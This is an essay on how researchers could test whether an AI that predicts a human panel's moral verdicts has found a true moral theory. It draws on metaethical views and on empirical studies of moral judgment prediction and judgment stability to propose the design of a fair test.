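An AI with a very high score may still have moral insight. It could have a true theory and also know where the panel will depart from it, just as Asha could learn the judge's habits without forgetting the law. But its score would then partly reflect its knowledge of the panel. To check for this, the researchers could give the written theory to someone who has seen none of the panel's verdicts and ask her to apply it to the same hundred cases. If her answers match the panel's in seventy-eight cases and the AI's predictions matched in ninety-one, the AI probably relied on something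 that isn't in the theory. The check is rough because she may read her own opinions into words such as "serious" and "harm".

### Can any result separate the two explanations?

The researchers could look for cases where a known bias should change people's verdicts. They might tell half the panel that Tom, the nurse, "lied" to the dying man about his son's phone call, and the other half that Tom "said something comforting that wasn't true". The facts are the same, so a moral theory must imply the same verdict in both versions. If the AI predicts that the first group will condemn Tom and the second will approve, at least one prediction didn't come from its theory.

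This only works for known biases, and the researchers may have to take sides in a moral dispute to decide what counts as a bias. Thomson came to think that people are mistaken to approve of turning the trolley, whereas Kamm thinks the difference between turning a trolley and pushing a man in front of it is morally important. If the researchers treat people's different reactions to those cases as a bias, they have already rejected Kamm's view.

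The researchers could also ask the AI to predict how verdicts will change as people reflect. Suppose 70 per cent of the panel condemn Tom at first, and the AI predicts that only 40 per cent will after a week of reading accounts by nurses and bereaved families. A program that had learned only people's first reactions would probably fail to predict this change. If verdicts on many subjects keep moving towards the theory as people learn more, that is some evidence that the theory is right and that people had disagreed with it out of ignorance.

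But reflection is also a psychological process, and an AI could learn how it usually goes. People who think for longer may find better reasons for a prejudice instead of giving it up. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects sufficiently advanced AIs to know how humans would extend their ethics to new cases. He is more worried about whether AIs will be disposed to reason that way themselves. An AI could predict everyone's considered verdicts without being disposed to act on any of them. Carlsmith also points out that an AI may know that people's answer to a question will depend on how it presents the question. In that case there may be no single reflective verdict for the AI to predict.

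A third approach is to compare reasons. Panel members could write down why they approve of Tom's lie before they see the AI's theory. If most of them say that the lie left nobody worse off, and the theory gives the same explanation, then the theory has matched more than their yes-or-no answers. But people are often wrong about why they judge as they do, and an AI that has read millions of human arguments should be good at producing reasons that humans accept.

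Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes moral reasoning from producing judgments that people find satisfying. Lu compares two programs that beat the best human players. Deep Blue won at chess largely by searching huge numbers of moves using rules that people had written. AlphaGo developed new strategies for the board game Go, which professionals began to study and copy. Lu suggests that we could similarly credit an AI with an ethics of its own if it responded to new cases in original ways, developed principles that nobody had supplied, and taught people something.

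Lu argues from how current language models work that they can't derive moral principles for themselves, but doesn't test this. The comparison with Go is also limited, because professionals could see that AlphaGo's strange moves won games, while philosophers who adopt an AI's strange principle have no similar result to check. And if AlphaGo had been tested only on predicting professionals' moves, its best new moves would have counted as errors. An AI with more moral insight than the panel would likewise be marked wrong where its judgments were better than the panel's.

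### What success would confirm on each view of morality

How much the psychological explanation matters depends on what makes a moral verdict correct, if anything does.

| View | What makes a verdict correct | What the AI's success would support |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal response theories | How people would respond under ideal conditions | The theory, as far as the panel's conditions are close to ideal |
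| Naturalist realism | Natural facts, such as facts about human needs | The theory, if people are good at detecting those facts |
| Non-naturalist realism | Moral facts that are not natural facts | The theory, for someone who already trusts moral intuition |
| Expressivism | Calling a verdict correct mainly expresses agreement with it | A description of the panel's attitudes, which other people may share |
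| Error theory | Nothing | A description of the panel's psychology |

In his ideal response theory, Roderick Firth (1952) held that an act is right if an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, calm, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) describes a constructivist view that appeals instead to each person's own reflection. On that view, a person has a reason to do something if they would judge that they have one in reflective equilibrium, whatever they think now.

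On either view, some facts about psychology also settle moral questions, so an AI that understood people well enough would understand morality too. But those facts concern ideal reflection, and a real panel falls short of it. If the panel's verdicts depart from the ideal in a fifth of cases, a true theory will match only 80 per cent of them. On the view Street describes, the verdicts are also evidence about an outsider's reasons only if that outsider would reflect as the panel does.

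Naturalist realists can check a theory against more than verdicts. In "Moral Realism" (1986, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, 2003), Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without realising it, and milk will make him worse. If he were fully rational and knew all the facts, he would want himself to want clear fluids in this situation, and Railton takes this to show what is good for him. Railton thinks facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings make this answer true and also explain the idealized response, whereas Firth thinks the idealized response is what makes such answers true.

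Someone who understands Lonnie's psychology will predict that he orders milk, while someone who understands what is good for him will predict that he feels worse afterwards, which can be checked within hours. Lonnie can learn from such results too. In Railton's story, he happens to drink some 7-Up, recovers, and eventually comes to want clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad. Railton thinks trial and error often brings people's wants closer to their interests, though not reliably. If he is right, a panel should be more trustworthy about matters where people live with the results of their choices, such as friendship, than about what they owe to people who will live in a thousand years.

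Boyd also thinks that moral inquiry relies on ordinary observation, including sympathy and people's observations of themselves, and that moral intuitions can't replace it. So for a naturalist, the researchers could look beyond the panel and compare how patients and their families fare in hospitals where staff tell comforting lies and in hospitals where they don't. If the AI's theory implies that such lies do no harm, but families who find out stop believing anything a nurse tells them, this would count against the theory even if every member of the panel had approved of Tom.

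This evidence has limits too. Railton calls what is good for Lonnie a *non-moral* good, and he accepts that a moral realist must also explain what makes acts right. Finding out how the porter's death would affect everyone doesn't tell us whether Nadia may kill him to save two other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* traces an older objection to naturalism back to G. E. Moore's work in 1903. Someone can accept that a policy does the most for human welfare and still sensibly ask whether it is good, which suggests that "good" doesn't mean "does the most for human welfare". Boyd replies that goodness can be a natural property even if no definition of the word reveals this. People used the word "water" for centuries before anyone knew that water was H₂O.

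Non-naturalists can't rely on this kind of evidence so directly. As Street describes their view, moral facts play no part in causal explanations. If so, something other than the act's wrongness must have caused the panel to condemn it.

Street argues that natural selection is a large part of why people hold the moral views they do. People in very different societies tend to think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness with kindness. Hardly anyone thinks a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. We would expect these attitudes if our ancestors' inclinations had helped them survive and reproduce. Street claims that people inherit basic tendencies that reflection and culture can build on, not whole moral judgments. She also warns that her account of evolution is partly speculative.

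Realists then face a dilemma. If evolution shaped our attitudes without any connection to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if most of our verdicts were true. If realists say instead that evolution favoured people who could grasp moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks it is a worse explanation of our attitudes than the one based only on survival and reproduction.

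Correct predictions do not help resolve this dilemma, because an AI could predict evolved attitudes whether or not they were true. *Moral lottery* (2011), a blog post replying to Street, says that people deciding what to believe have to bring everything they find plausible into wide reflective equilibrium. A realist may therefore keep relying on her moral convictions while she thinks about where they came from. That seems reasonable, but it means she must trust the panel's verdicts before the test begins.

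Boyd draws a more hopeful conclusion from evolution. If goodness consists largely in meeting human needs, people's ability to recognise many of their own and others' needs is hardly an accident, since creatures without it would have fared badly. Street thinks naturalists who are realists in her sense still face the dilemma. Even if Boyd is right, evolution gives more reason to expect people to notice the needs of relatives and allies than of distant strangers or pigs.

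An expressivist would say that the ninety-one correct predictions mainly tell us about the panel's attitudes. Someone who shares those attitudes may also say that the AI's theory is right, but she is then taking a moral stand of her own. The theory could still help her work out what she is likely to think about cases she hasn't considered.

Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgments aim to describe moral facts, but they think there are no such facts. On this view, the panel can't be right about what is morally wrong, even some of the time, and the AI has only learned about people. Error theorists who think moral talk is worth keeping for practical purposes might still use the AI's theory to settle disputes. *Ethics Without Errors* argues that deciding what to do with moral talk is harder than some error theorists suppose, partly because some proposals may conflict with their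 own reasons for rejecting moral truth.

### Whose reflection, and where does it end?

The result of a test against reflective verdicts depends on who does the reflecting. Carlsmith thinks there may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care whether an AI extends them in "our" way, even if they can't say what that way is. He therefore wants AIs to be good at "human-like philosophy", the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. Teaching an AI to do this may be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics.

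Carlsmith accepts that different people may endorse different ways of reflecting, and he doesn't say whose should count. He also observes that forecasters can eventually check their forecasts against events, while philosophers can only see where opinion settles, which is a much weaker guide to the truth. If he is right about pigs, an AI that predicts one panel's verdicts about them has learned how that panel extends its values. It may predict the verdicts of a panel from another country badly without being any worse at ethics.

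Even one person's reflection may not have a single end point. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith examined the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever she would value after an ideal process of reflection. He found the view attractive but could not find a satisfactory way to choose the process. She could be given all the facts, but they wouldn't tell her how to weigh conflicting desires, and a being that could hold them all in mind might be so unlike her that she would have no reason to trust it. She could choose the process by her present standards, but she may be undecided about them, and if they settle everything, she can never find out that they were mistaken. Letting her idealized self choose is circular, because who that self is depends on which process is chosen.

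The result may also depend on the order in which she meets the arguments, much as chance sometimes decided which equilibrium Freivogel's simulated agents reached. In the AI experiment, this could change which theory wins. The AI's theory matched seventeen of the twenty verdicts on which it disagreed with its rival. Suppose a similar panel reads the same material in the opposite order and reverses ten of those seventeen verdicts but none of the other three. The AI's theory would then match seven of the twenty and its rival thirteen, even though both panels had the same information.

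Carlsmith thinks some conclusions would survive almost any reasonable process of idealization. For example, he doesn't expect any plausible idealized version of himself to want to torture cats. He is willing to tolerate much disagreement about the rest. That attitude is sensible for someone deciding how to live, but the researchers need verdicts on cases where serious theories disagree, and those verdicts are probably the most likely to depend on the process.

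He also denies that people must accept the values of their idealized selves. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose a generous woman learns that it would do the same to her. After reading it, she would believe that it had opened her eyes. Even if an AI predicted this change perfectly, she could still reasonably decide not to read the book.

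## How well do AI systems predict moral verdicts on new cases?

Researchers have trained AI systems to predict people's moral verdicts since about 2020. The systems do fairly well on held-out cases that resemble their training cases, but there is much less evidence about how they do on unfamiliar kinds of cases.

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a large collection of short moral scenarios labeled with people's judgments. They held back some scenarios as an ordinary test set and made a harder set by filtering out scenarios that models could get right from superficial clues in the wording. The models of the time did much worse on the harder set, so part of their success on the ordinary one probably came from those clues. Most people agreed about most of the scenarios, so few of the scenarios could have distinguished between serious moral theories.

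The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in 2021. Its builders trained a language model on many ordinary Americans' moral judgments, and anyone could type in an act and receive a verdict. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, they trace their approach to Rawls, although he wanted principles that would reproduce people's judgments and Delphi produced only the judgments. They report that Delphi handled new situations better than general-purpose language models did, but that its verdicts reflected pervasive biases and little knowledge of other cultures.

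### Using a neural network to find what a theory missed

In one earlier project, a machine helped people build a descriptive theory from verdicts, that is, a theory about which choices people make rather than which are right. The verdicts came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people in more than two hundred countries how a driverless car should act when it must kill one of two groups. It collected about forty million decisions. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used the 15.2 million in which an empty car either stays in its lane and kills one group of pedestrians or swerves and kills another.

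They began with a simple theory. It gives a value to each of twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a criminal or a dog, and adds up the values in each group. It then subtracts a penalty if the car would have to swerve to save the group, and another if the group is crossing illegally. If the totals for the two groups are *V*₁ and *V*₂, the probability that a person saves the first group is

e^*V*₁ ÷ (e^*V*₁ + e^*V*₂).

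With totals of 2 and 1, for example, 73 per cent of people should save the first group. The theory has twenty-two adjustable numbers.

Next, they trained a neural network on the same decisions. The network received the same facts about each dilemma but could combine them in any way, using more than three thousand parameters. They fitted both the theory and the network to 80 per cent of the decisions and tested their predictions on the other 20 per cent. The theory predicted better when there were few decisions to fit, but the network did better with more data, which suggested that people's choices had some pattern the theory did not capture.

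A researcher would normally look for the pattern in the dilemmas where the theory's predictions are furthest from the data, but among so many dilemmas, the largest misses are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 people chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. The theory had predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues found forty-four similar dilemmas, and in each of them only 11 to 26 per cent of people chose to kill the humans. The data for that one dilemma were probably faulty, and changing the theory to fit them would have been overfitting.

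They therefore looked for the dilemmas where the theory was furthest from the *network*. Their reason can be put as an equation. Let *f* be the share of people who would really make a certain choice, *g* the share the theory predicts and *y* the share in the data. If the noise in the data is random, then on average

(*y* − *g*)² = (*f* − *g*)² + the variance of the noise.

Comparing the theory with the data mixes the theory's real errors with noise. Comparing it with the network removes that noise but adds the network's own errors, so the method helps only when the network is closer to the truth than the data are. Nobody can observe *f* directly, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had enough data once the network predicted better than the theory, which is only a rough guide.

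The researchers then read through the largest disagreements and looked for what they had in common. The very largest were over dilemmas in which the car was heading for a human crossing illegally, with an animal crossing legally in the other lane. In one of these, the theory predicted that 70 per cent of people would kill the human, the network predicted 27 per cent, and the true figure was 30 per cent. The theory's two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. So the researchers added a principle that humans should be saved before animals, regardless of lane or signal. They also found a preference for the young over the old further down the list.

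The designers of the Moral Machine had built six contrasts into it, including these two, and the researchers also added principles for the other four. They refitted the theory, compared it with the network again, and repeated these steps three more times. They stopped when the theory and the network predicted about equally well.

| | Held-out decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
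| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting theory) | 75.6% |
| With the six added principles | 76.0% |
| Final theory | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always predicting the majority choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

No system can predict every decision, because people disagree about the same dilemma. The last row estimates the best possible score, which may be slightly too high because the majorities came from the same decisions they were used to predict. The final theory scored only 1.2 percentage points higher than the starting one, but that was a quarter of the gap to the estimated maximum. It also predicted decisions as well as the network did, and a person can read it. The Akaike criterion would not have given the researchers a reason to prefer the shorter theory. With millions of decisions, its penalty for extra parameters hardly matters, and the network scored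 better on the criterion despite having three thousand parameters.

The held-out decisions involved the same twenty characters, the same crossing signals and the same choice between staying and swerving as the decisions used for fitting, so they were not about new kinds of case.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with new participants. In the first, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other humans. In the second, people were more lenient about illegal crossing when the group consisted only of children than when an adult was with them. Three of the four differences the researchers had predicted appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons they had expected to show no difference showed none. In the third, which involved crossings without a signal, people treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as about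 halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian, but treated a man or a large person almost like an illegal one. All eight predictions for that experiment were correct.

These results are good evidence that the patterns were not flukes, but the researchers had first found them in Moral Machine dilemmas of the same kind, so the experiments tested the theory on new people more than on new cases. The results also show what a theory built only to match verdicts will contain. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people may have been looking for an excuse to save whomever they already preferred. A theory that reproduces this habit describes them accurately, but nobody would propose it as an account of what a car ought to do.

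The researchers used the network to find where the theory was wrong, but not to propose the new principles. They thought a person should do that, partly because a person can tell a meaningful feature from an accident of the data.

### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

By 2025, general-purpose language models could discuss almost any moral question, and many researchers had become more interested in how the models reasoned than in their verdicts. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI has to act by itself, for example by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

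Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the marking schemes, one for each dilemma. Each scheme has at least twenty criteria, such as whether the answer mentions a certain person's interests, and each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. A second expert reviewed each scheme. A language model marked the answers because there were over 23,000 criteria in total.

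The fourteen models that the researchers tested met, on average, 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of the criteria for weighing considerations against one another logically. (These are averages of each model's scores. The text of the paper gives lower figures, 77.5 and 41.5 per cent.) A model's scores in mathematics and programming barely predicted how well it would do on this test.

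The scoring is designed to measure how good a model's argument is, not whether the model can predict a verdict. The designers asked experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions about thirty of the dilemmas, and the two sets received average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be chance. This is a sensible way to mark an essay on a disputed question. But if the AI's theory implied that Tom was permitted to lie to the dying man, and a rival theory implied that he was not, equally good arguments for the two verdicts would get the same mark.

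Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the low scores came from the way the models were tested. The philosophers' marking schemes listed everything a good answer might consider, but the models had only answered the question, and a good answer need not mention everything. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write their own marking schemes for a hundred of the dilemmas and checked how much of the philosophers' schemes they covered. Three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent, whereas their ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72 per cent against the philosophers' schemes.

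The models also raised points that the philosophers had left out. In a hundred dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, there were 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only a philosopher had made, summed over eleven models. But not every extra point is a good one, and a longer list will usually contain more extra points.

Four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent of the philosophers' schemes, nearly as much as the leading models, although their ordinary answers scored only 53 to 58 per cent. Perhaps even small models can identify which considerations matter in a moral dilemma, or perhaps listing considerations is easy and deciding which should win is hard. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a sound answer. The second ability matters more for predicting verdicts, because people who disagree about Tom can usually agree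 that his patient's comfort and his own honesty are both relevant.

### Has the AI already read the case?

In the AI experiment, the researchers can withhold a hundred of the panel's verdicts, but they can't withhold the text a language model was already trained on. That text probably includes many of the best-known thought experiments, philosophers' arguments about them, and surveys of public opinion. If Bridge is one of the held-out cases, the model can predict from this text that most people will condemn the pushing. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the model derived it from its theory.

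Writing a new story only partly solves the problem. Suppose researchers invent a case in which a submarine captain can save five divers by flooding a compartment with one sailor in it. The case is unpublished, but anyone who knows the trolley problem will recognise the choice, and the model may have learned how people respond to it in many other settings. Its prediction would then be new only in details that don't affect the verdict.

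Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, distrust the existing tests of moral values both because of this kind of exposure and because models now get close to full marks on them. They cite a test by Duan and colleagues that keeps changing its scenarios, on which models did much worse than on fixed ones. That is a reason for caution about scores on familiar cases, but Duan's test measures whether what a model writes is morally acceptable, not whether the model can predict what people will say.

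MoReBench's designers planned to keep half of the dilemmas secret, which gives some protection against models having seen them in training. However, the reported scores are for the half they meant to publish, and Zhu and Lazar also used published dilemmas. Some of the models that Zhu and Lazar tested came out after MoReBench, so they could have read the philosophers' marking schemes. The four small models came out before it and still covered over 80 per cent, so memory of the schemes can't explain most of the result. These models may still have read some of the dilemmas, since many came from earlier collections or from ethics debates and case studies.

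Another way to check for memorisation is to alter a familiar dilemma. If the side track in a trolley problem is empty, a model that still discusses sacrificing one person to save five is answering from memory. Researchers can also add details that should make no difference. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues found in 2026 that irrelevant emotional details changed language models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show some human biases more strongly than people do when making moral decisions.

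These findings count against relying on a model's own moral judgment. They are less clear evidence about how well it can predict other people's judgments, because irrelevant details change human verdicts too, and a model that predicts the panel's verdicts well has to reproduce the panel's mistakes.

### How often do people change their own verdicts?

How accurately a system can predict people's moral verdicts is limited by how consistent those verdicts are. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. The participants rated each act from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated it again about a week later with the characters' names changed. On average, 14 per cent of the ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other, and another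 11 per cent moved to or from the neutral midpoint. Ratings were most stable for a transplant case, where 8 per cent changed sides.

There was little sign that people had changed their minds for good reasons, which would have made their second verdicts better than their first. When 241 of the participants rated the dilemmas a third time, those who had changed before were more likely to change again. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds.

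Suppose each person has a settled verdict on a case and departs from it at random with probability *s*. Two verdicts from the same person on that case will then differ with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). If that probability is 0.14, *s* is about 0.076. A system that knew everyone's settled verdicts would correctly predict what one person will say on one day about 92 per cent of the time, so 91 correct predictions out of 100 would be close to the best possible.

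Random slips matter less if researchers use the majority verdict of a large panel. If the settled verdicts of a hundred people split 60 to 40, slips at this rate would almost never reverse the majority, but if they split 52 to 48, slips would reverse it about one time in five. Such close splits are probably more common in cases on which serious moral theories disagree.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, also found that people are less consistent about harder cases. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how long they had waited, how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had sixty comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the details in a different order each time.

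The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Even a system that always predicted a person's usual answer would therefore have been wrong up to a fifth of the time on the harder comparisons.

Keswani and colleagues trained simple models to predict each person's choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 per cent higher for inconsistent people than for consistent ones, and rose over time for the inconsistent group. Some participants seemed to be simplifying, because their later choices depended on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. The researchers point out that it is hard to tell from choices alone why someone changed, although the reason matters a great deal. A person who stops caring about a patient's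 past crimes may have thought hard about it or may be getting tired.

A larger panel does not cancel influences that push everyone in the same direction. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which people read moral cases affects their verdicts, and that it affects professional philosophers about as much as anyone else.

A 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated a version of Bystander on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Those who read it first gave it an average of 3.2. Those who had just read about someone killing a person by pushing him into a trolley's path, or by dropping him through a trapdoor,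 gave it an average of 4.2. The order of the cases therefore shifted the average from mild approval to mild disapproval.

The philosophers did no better than the others on this, and those who claimed expertise on the trolley problem did no better than the rest. Among the ninety-nine ethics specialists in one comparison, 26 per cent rated the two cases the same when Bystander came first, compared with 56 per cent when it came second.

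Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save all or none. Of the philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32 per cent did when the same options were described in terms of lives saved.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order and wording affected their answers just as much. The result shows that researchers can't turn ordinary verdicts into reflective ones merely by asking people to think carefully. A week of reading and discussion might still work, since fifteen seconds is a very short time to reflect.

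The way researchers ask for a verdict can also reverse which of two acts people judge to be morally better, as Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals*, across six studies with 719 people. A theory that correctly predicts one of the two rankings therefore gets the other wrong.

### Predicting verdicts and stating a theory

An AI can predict verdicts without being able to say what makes them correct. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) separate two tasks that researchers often confuse. In the first, a model receives a moral question and predicts how a certain population's judgments will be distributed. In the second, it receives a question and a moral theory, and has to derive a judgment from the theory by a valid argument.

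A model can be good at either task and bad at the other. It might correctly predict that 60 per cent of nurses would condemn Tom's lie but be unable to argue for or against it. Or it might correctly derive from utilitarianism that the lie was permitted, even though most people reject that conclusion.

Kierans and colleagues reviewed nine datasets and benchmarks and found that some are presented as tests of the second task but test something closer to the first. One, the LLM Ethics Benchmark, is presented as a measure of how well models apply moral principles, but it scores them with a psychological framework that records which concerns people have, such as harm and fairness. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both care a great deal about harm and still disagree about whether Nadia may kill the porter.

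One part of MoReBench tests the second task by giving models 150 dilemmas and telling them to reason according to one of five moral theories. The models averaged about 65 per cent on the utilitarian and Kantian versions, 58 per cent on Aristotle's virtue ethics, and 57 per cent on a theory that bases morality on mutually beneficial agreement. So they were only moderately good at using theories that philosophers have explained in print many times, although the marking schemes have the same limits as the others.

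The AI experiment gives the model a third task, which is to find the theory from a set of verdicts. None of the studies described above asked an AI to write a general moral theory from one set of verdicts and then tested that theory on another. Agrawal and colleagues came closest, with an explicit theory that predicted held-out decisions as well as the network did. But people wrote the theory's principles, and it covered only one kind of traffic accident.

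A model that predicts verdicts well might still fail at this third task. Kierans and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, who gave language models two standard questionnaires, one about moral values in the abstract and one asking for judgments of particular wrongs. The models were consistent within each questionnaire, but their judgments conflicted with the values they endorsed. If such a model were asked for the theory behind its verdicts, it could easily give a plausible theory that implies different verdicts from the ones it gives.

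## What would a fair test of an AI's moral theory require?

If an AI can state one theory and judge cases by another, researchers have to decide which they are testing. To test the stated theory, they need to record it before anyone writes the test cases.

### Writing the theory down and applying it

The AI sets out its principles, defines its main terms, explains what to do when principles conflict and lists the kinds of case the theory covers. The researchers then leave the text with somebody outside the project. If the theory forbids only lies that leave somebody worse off, for example, the AI has to specify in the text whether a comforting lie leaves a dying man worse off. Otherwise it could decide what "worse off" means after hearing what the panel thinks of Tom, the nurse.

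The text should also be short and plain. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls required that an average competent person be able to apply the principles without special training in logic or mathematics. Without a limit like this, an AI could submit ten thousand pages of exceptions that described the panel's habits more than they explained its verdicts.

Other people then work out what the theory implies about each case, so that the AI can't adjust its interpretation to match the panel's verdicts. Five people who haven't seen those verdicts could do this separately.

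The five people deriving the theory's verdicts may disagree more than the researchers expect. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three AI models judged whether various responses complied with the document in which OpenAI sets out how its own models should behave. Any two of the three agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, largely because they interpreted the same principles differently. If people disagree this much about the AI's theory, the theory makes no definite prediction in many cases. The researchers could count a prediction only when at least four of the five people derive the same verdict, and publish how often fewer than four agree. If a theory gives a clear answer in only 50 of 200 cases and is right in 45 of those, "90 per cent correct" makes its record look much better than it is.

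Rival theories also need to be written out. Kierans and colleagues point out that researchers have no shared record of what each moral theory implies, so a model may do well on one version of consequentialism and badly on another. If supporters of each rival write its text, the AI's theory can't come out ahead just because a rival was misrepresented.

### Cases on which the theories disagree

People should write the test cases after the AI has submitted its theory, so that the cases can't have influenced it. New cases also reduce Powers's worry that there are too few good ones to hold back. The writers shouldn't know the theory, or they might avoid or target its weak points. Once the writers have finished, the researchers can pick out the cases on which the theories give different verdicts.

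*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this selection can matter. The researchers compared six neural networks as possible models of how people judge the difference between two faces. No network stood out as the best on randomly chosen pairs of faces, or on pairs that ranged evenly from identical to very different. On the evenly ranged pairs, all six predicted people's judgments almost as well as any model could. The researchers then generated pairs designed to make the networks disagree, and one network did clearly better than the other five. It did so again on a new set of such pairs.

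However, the winning network had an advantage because it was trained with the same face-generating software that produced the test faces. A moral test would have a similar flaw if the AI wrote the cases, since it might choose mostly situations its theory handles well.

Researchers can find cases on which moral theories disagree without knowing the right answers, as *Controversial stimuli* (2019) points out about image recognition. The test should also include some ordinary cases, because a theory could get most of the disputed ones right and still permit torture for fun.

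One of the rivals should be a model that only imitates the panel. The researchers train it on the same three hundred verdicts and have it predict the rest without stating a theory. It may well get the highest score, since it can learn the panel's mistakes, so total scores are weak evidence about the theory. The most useful cases are those where the imitator predicts that the panel will reject the theory's verdict. If the panel accepts the theory's verdict in most of these cases, the theory has captured something the imitator missed, though a better imitator might have found it too.

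### The panel and the rules for excluding verdicts

Neither the panel nor whoever presents the cases should have seen the theory. Panel members should get the relevant facts, time to think and a chance to ask questions. They should judge each case twice, some weeks apart, because many people's verdicts change for no good reason. They should also write down their reasons, because a theory that matches their verdicts may still explain them in a way they would reject. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), language models mostly gave the same moral labels as the majority of human annotators, but often chose different grounds for them.

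If a third of competent judges say one thing, a third say the opposite and the rest don't know, Rawls would use none of their judgments. The researchers could likewise require at least 65 per cent of the panel to agree before using a case. People often disagree about the same cases that theories disagree about, so this rule may remove many of the best test cases. The researchers should report how many cases it removes.

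They also decide beforehand when to exclude a person's verdict. They might exclude anyone who fails a question about the facts of the case, stands to gain from the answer, or has read about the theory. Someone who can't see the verdicts should apply these rules, so that nobody can use them to remove answers that conflict with the theory, which can make the test circular.

### Twenty cases or four situations?

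Suppose two theories agree on 180 of a test's 200 cases, so only the remaining 20 can favour one over the other. The panel sides with the first theory in 16 of those cases and with the second in 4.

Suppose also that one of the theories is correct about all 20, and that the panel is right 80 per cent of the time. Each verdict for the first theory then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, and each verdict against it divides them by 4. If the cases are independent, the likelihood ratio is

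4¹⁶ ÷ 4⁴ = 4¹² ≈ 17 million.

But the 20 cases might be variants of only four situations. One could be a nurse's comforting lie, retold with a doctor, a chaplain or a neighbour. Suppose three situations account for the 16 verdicts in favour of the first theory, and the fourth accounts for the 4 against. If the panel reacts to the basic situation and the altered details make no difference, it has really made four judgments, and they split three to one. The ratio is then

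4³ ÷ 4¹ = 4² = 16.

More variants won't help if the panel has misjudged comforting lies, because it will make the same mistake about the chaplain as about the nurse. A theory that passed because of that mistake could still fail when tested on a new situation.

Even a varied set of cases can't rule out a bias that affects all of them. The last column of the table allows for a 1 per cent chance that a shared bias makes the panel side with the first theory 80 per cent of the time, whichever theory is correct.

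| Test | Judgments for and against the first theory | Likelihood ratio | Ratio with a 1% chance of shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent cases | 16 to 4 | 17 million | 100 |
| 20 variants of four situations | 3 to 1 | 16 | 14 |
| 200 variants of the same four situations | 3 to 1 | 16 | 14 |
| 40 variants of eight situations | 6 to 2 | 256 | 72 |

With that small chance of bias, no number of cases can raise the ratio above 100. Anyone who reports odds of millions to one from a single panel has assumed such a bias is practically impossible.

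Real variants will usually fall between the two extremes, because changing a detail sometimes changes what people are judging. Before the test, someone who hasn't seen the verdicts should group the cases into situations, with two cases in the same group if the same mistake would probably affect both. Zhang and colleagues used a program to select scenarios with different text, but this wouldn't be enough, because a program that compares texts might treat a runaway trolley and a flooding submarine as unrelated even though both cases are about whether someone may kill one person to save five.

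### What should happen when a prediction fails?

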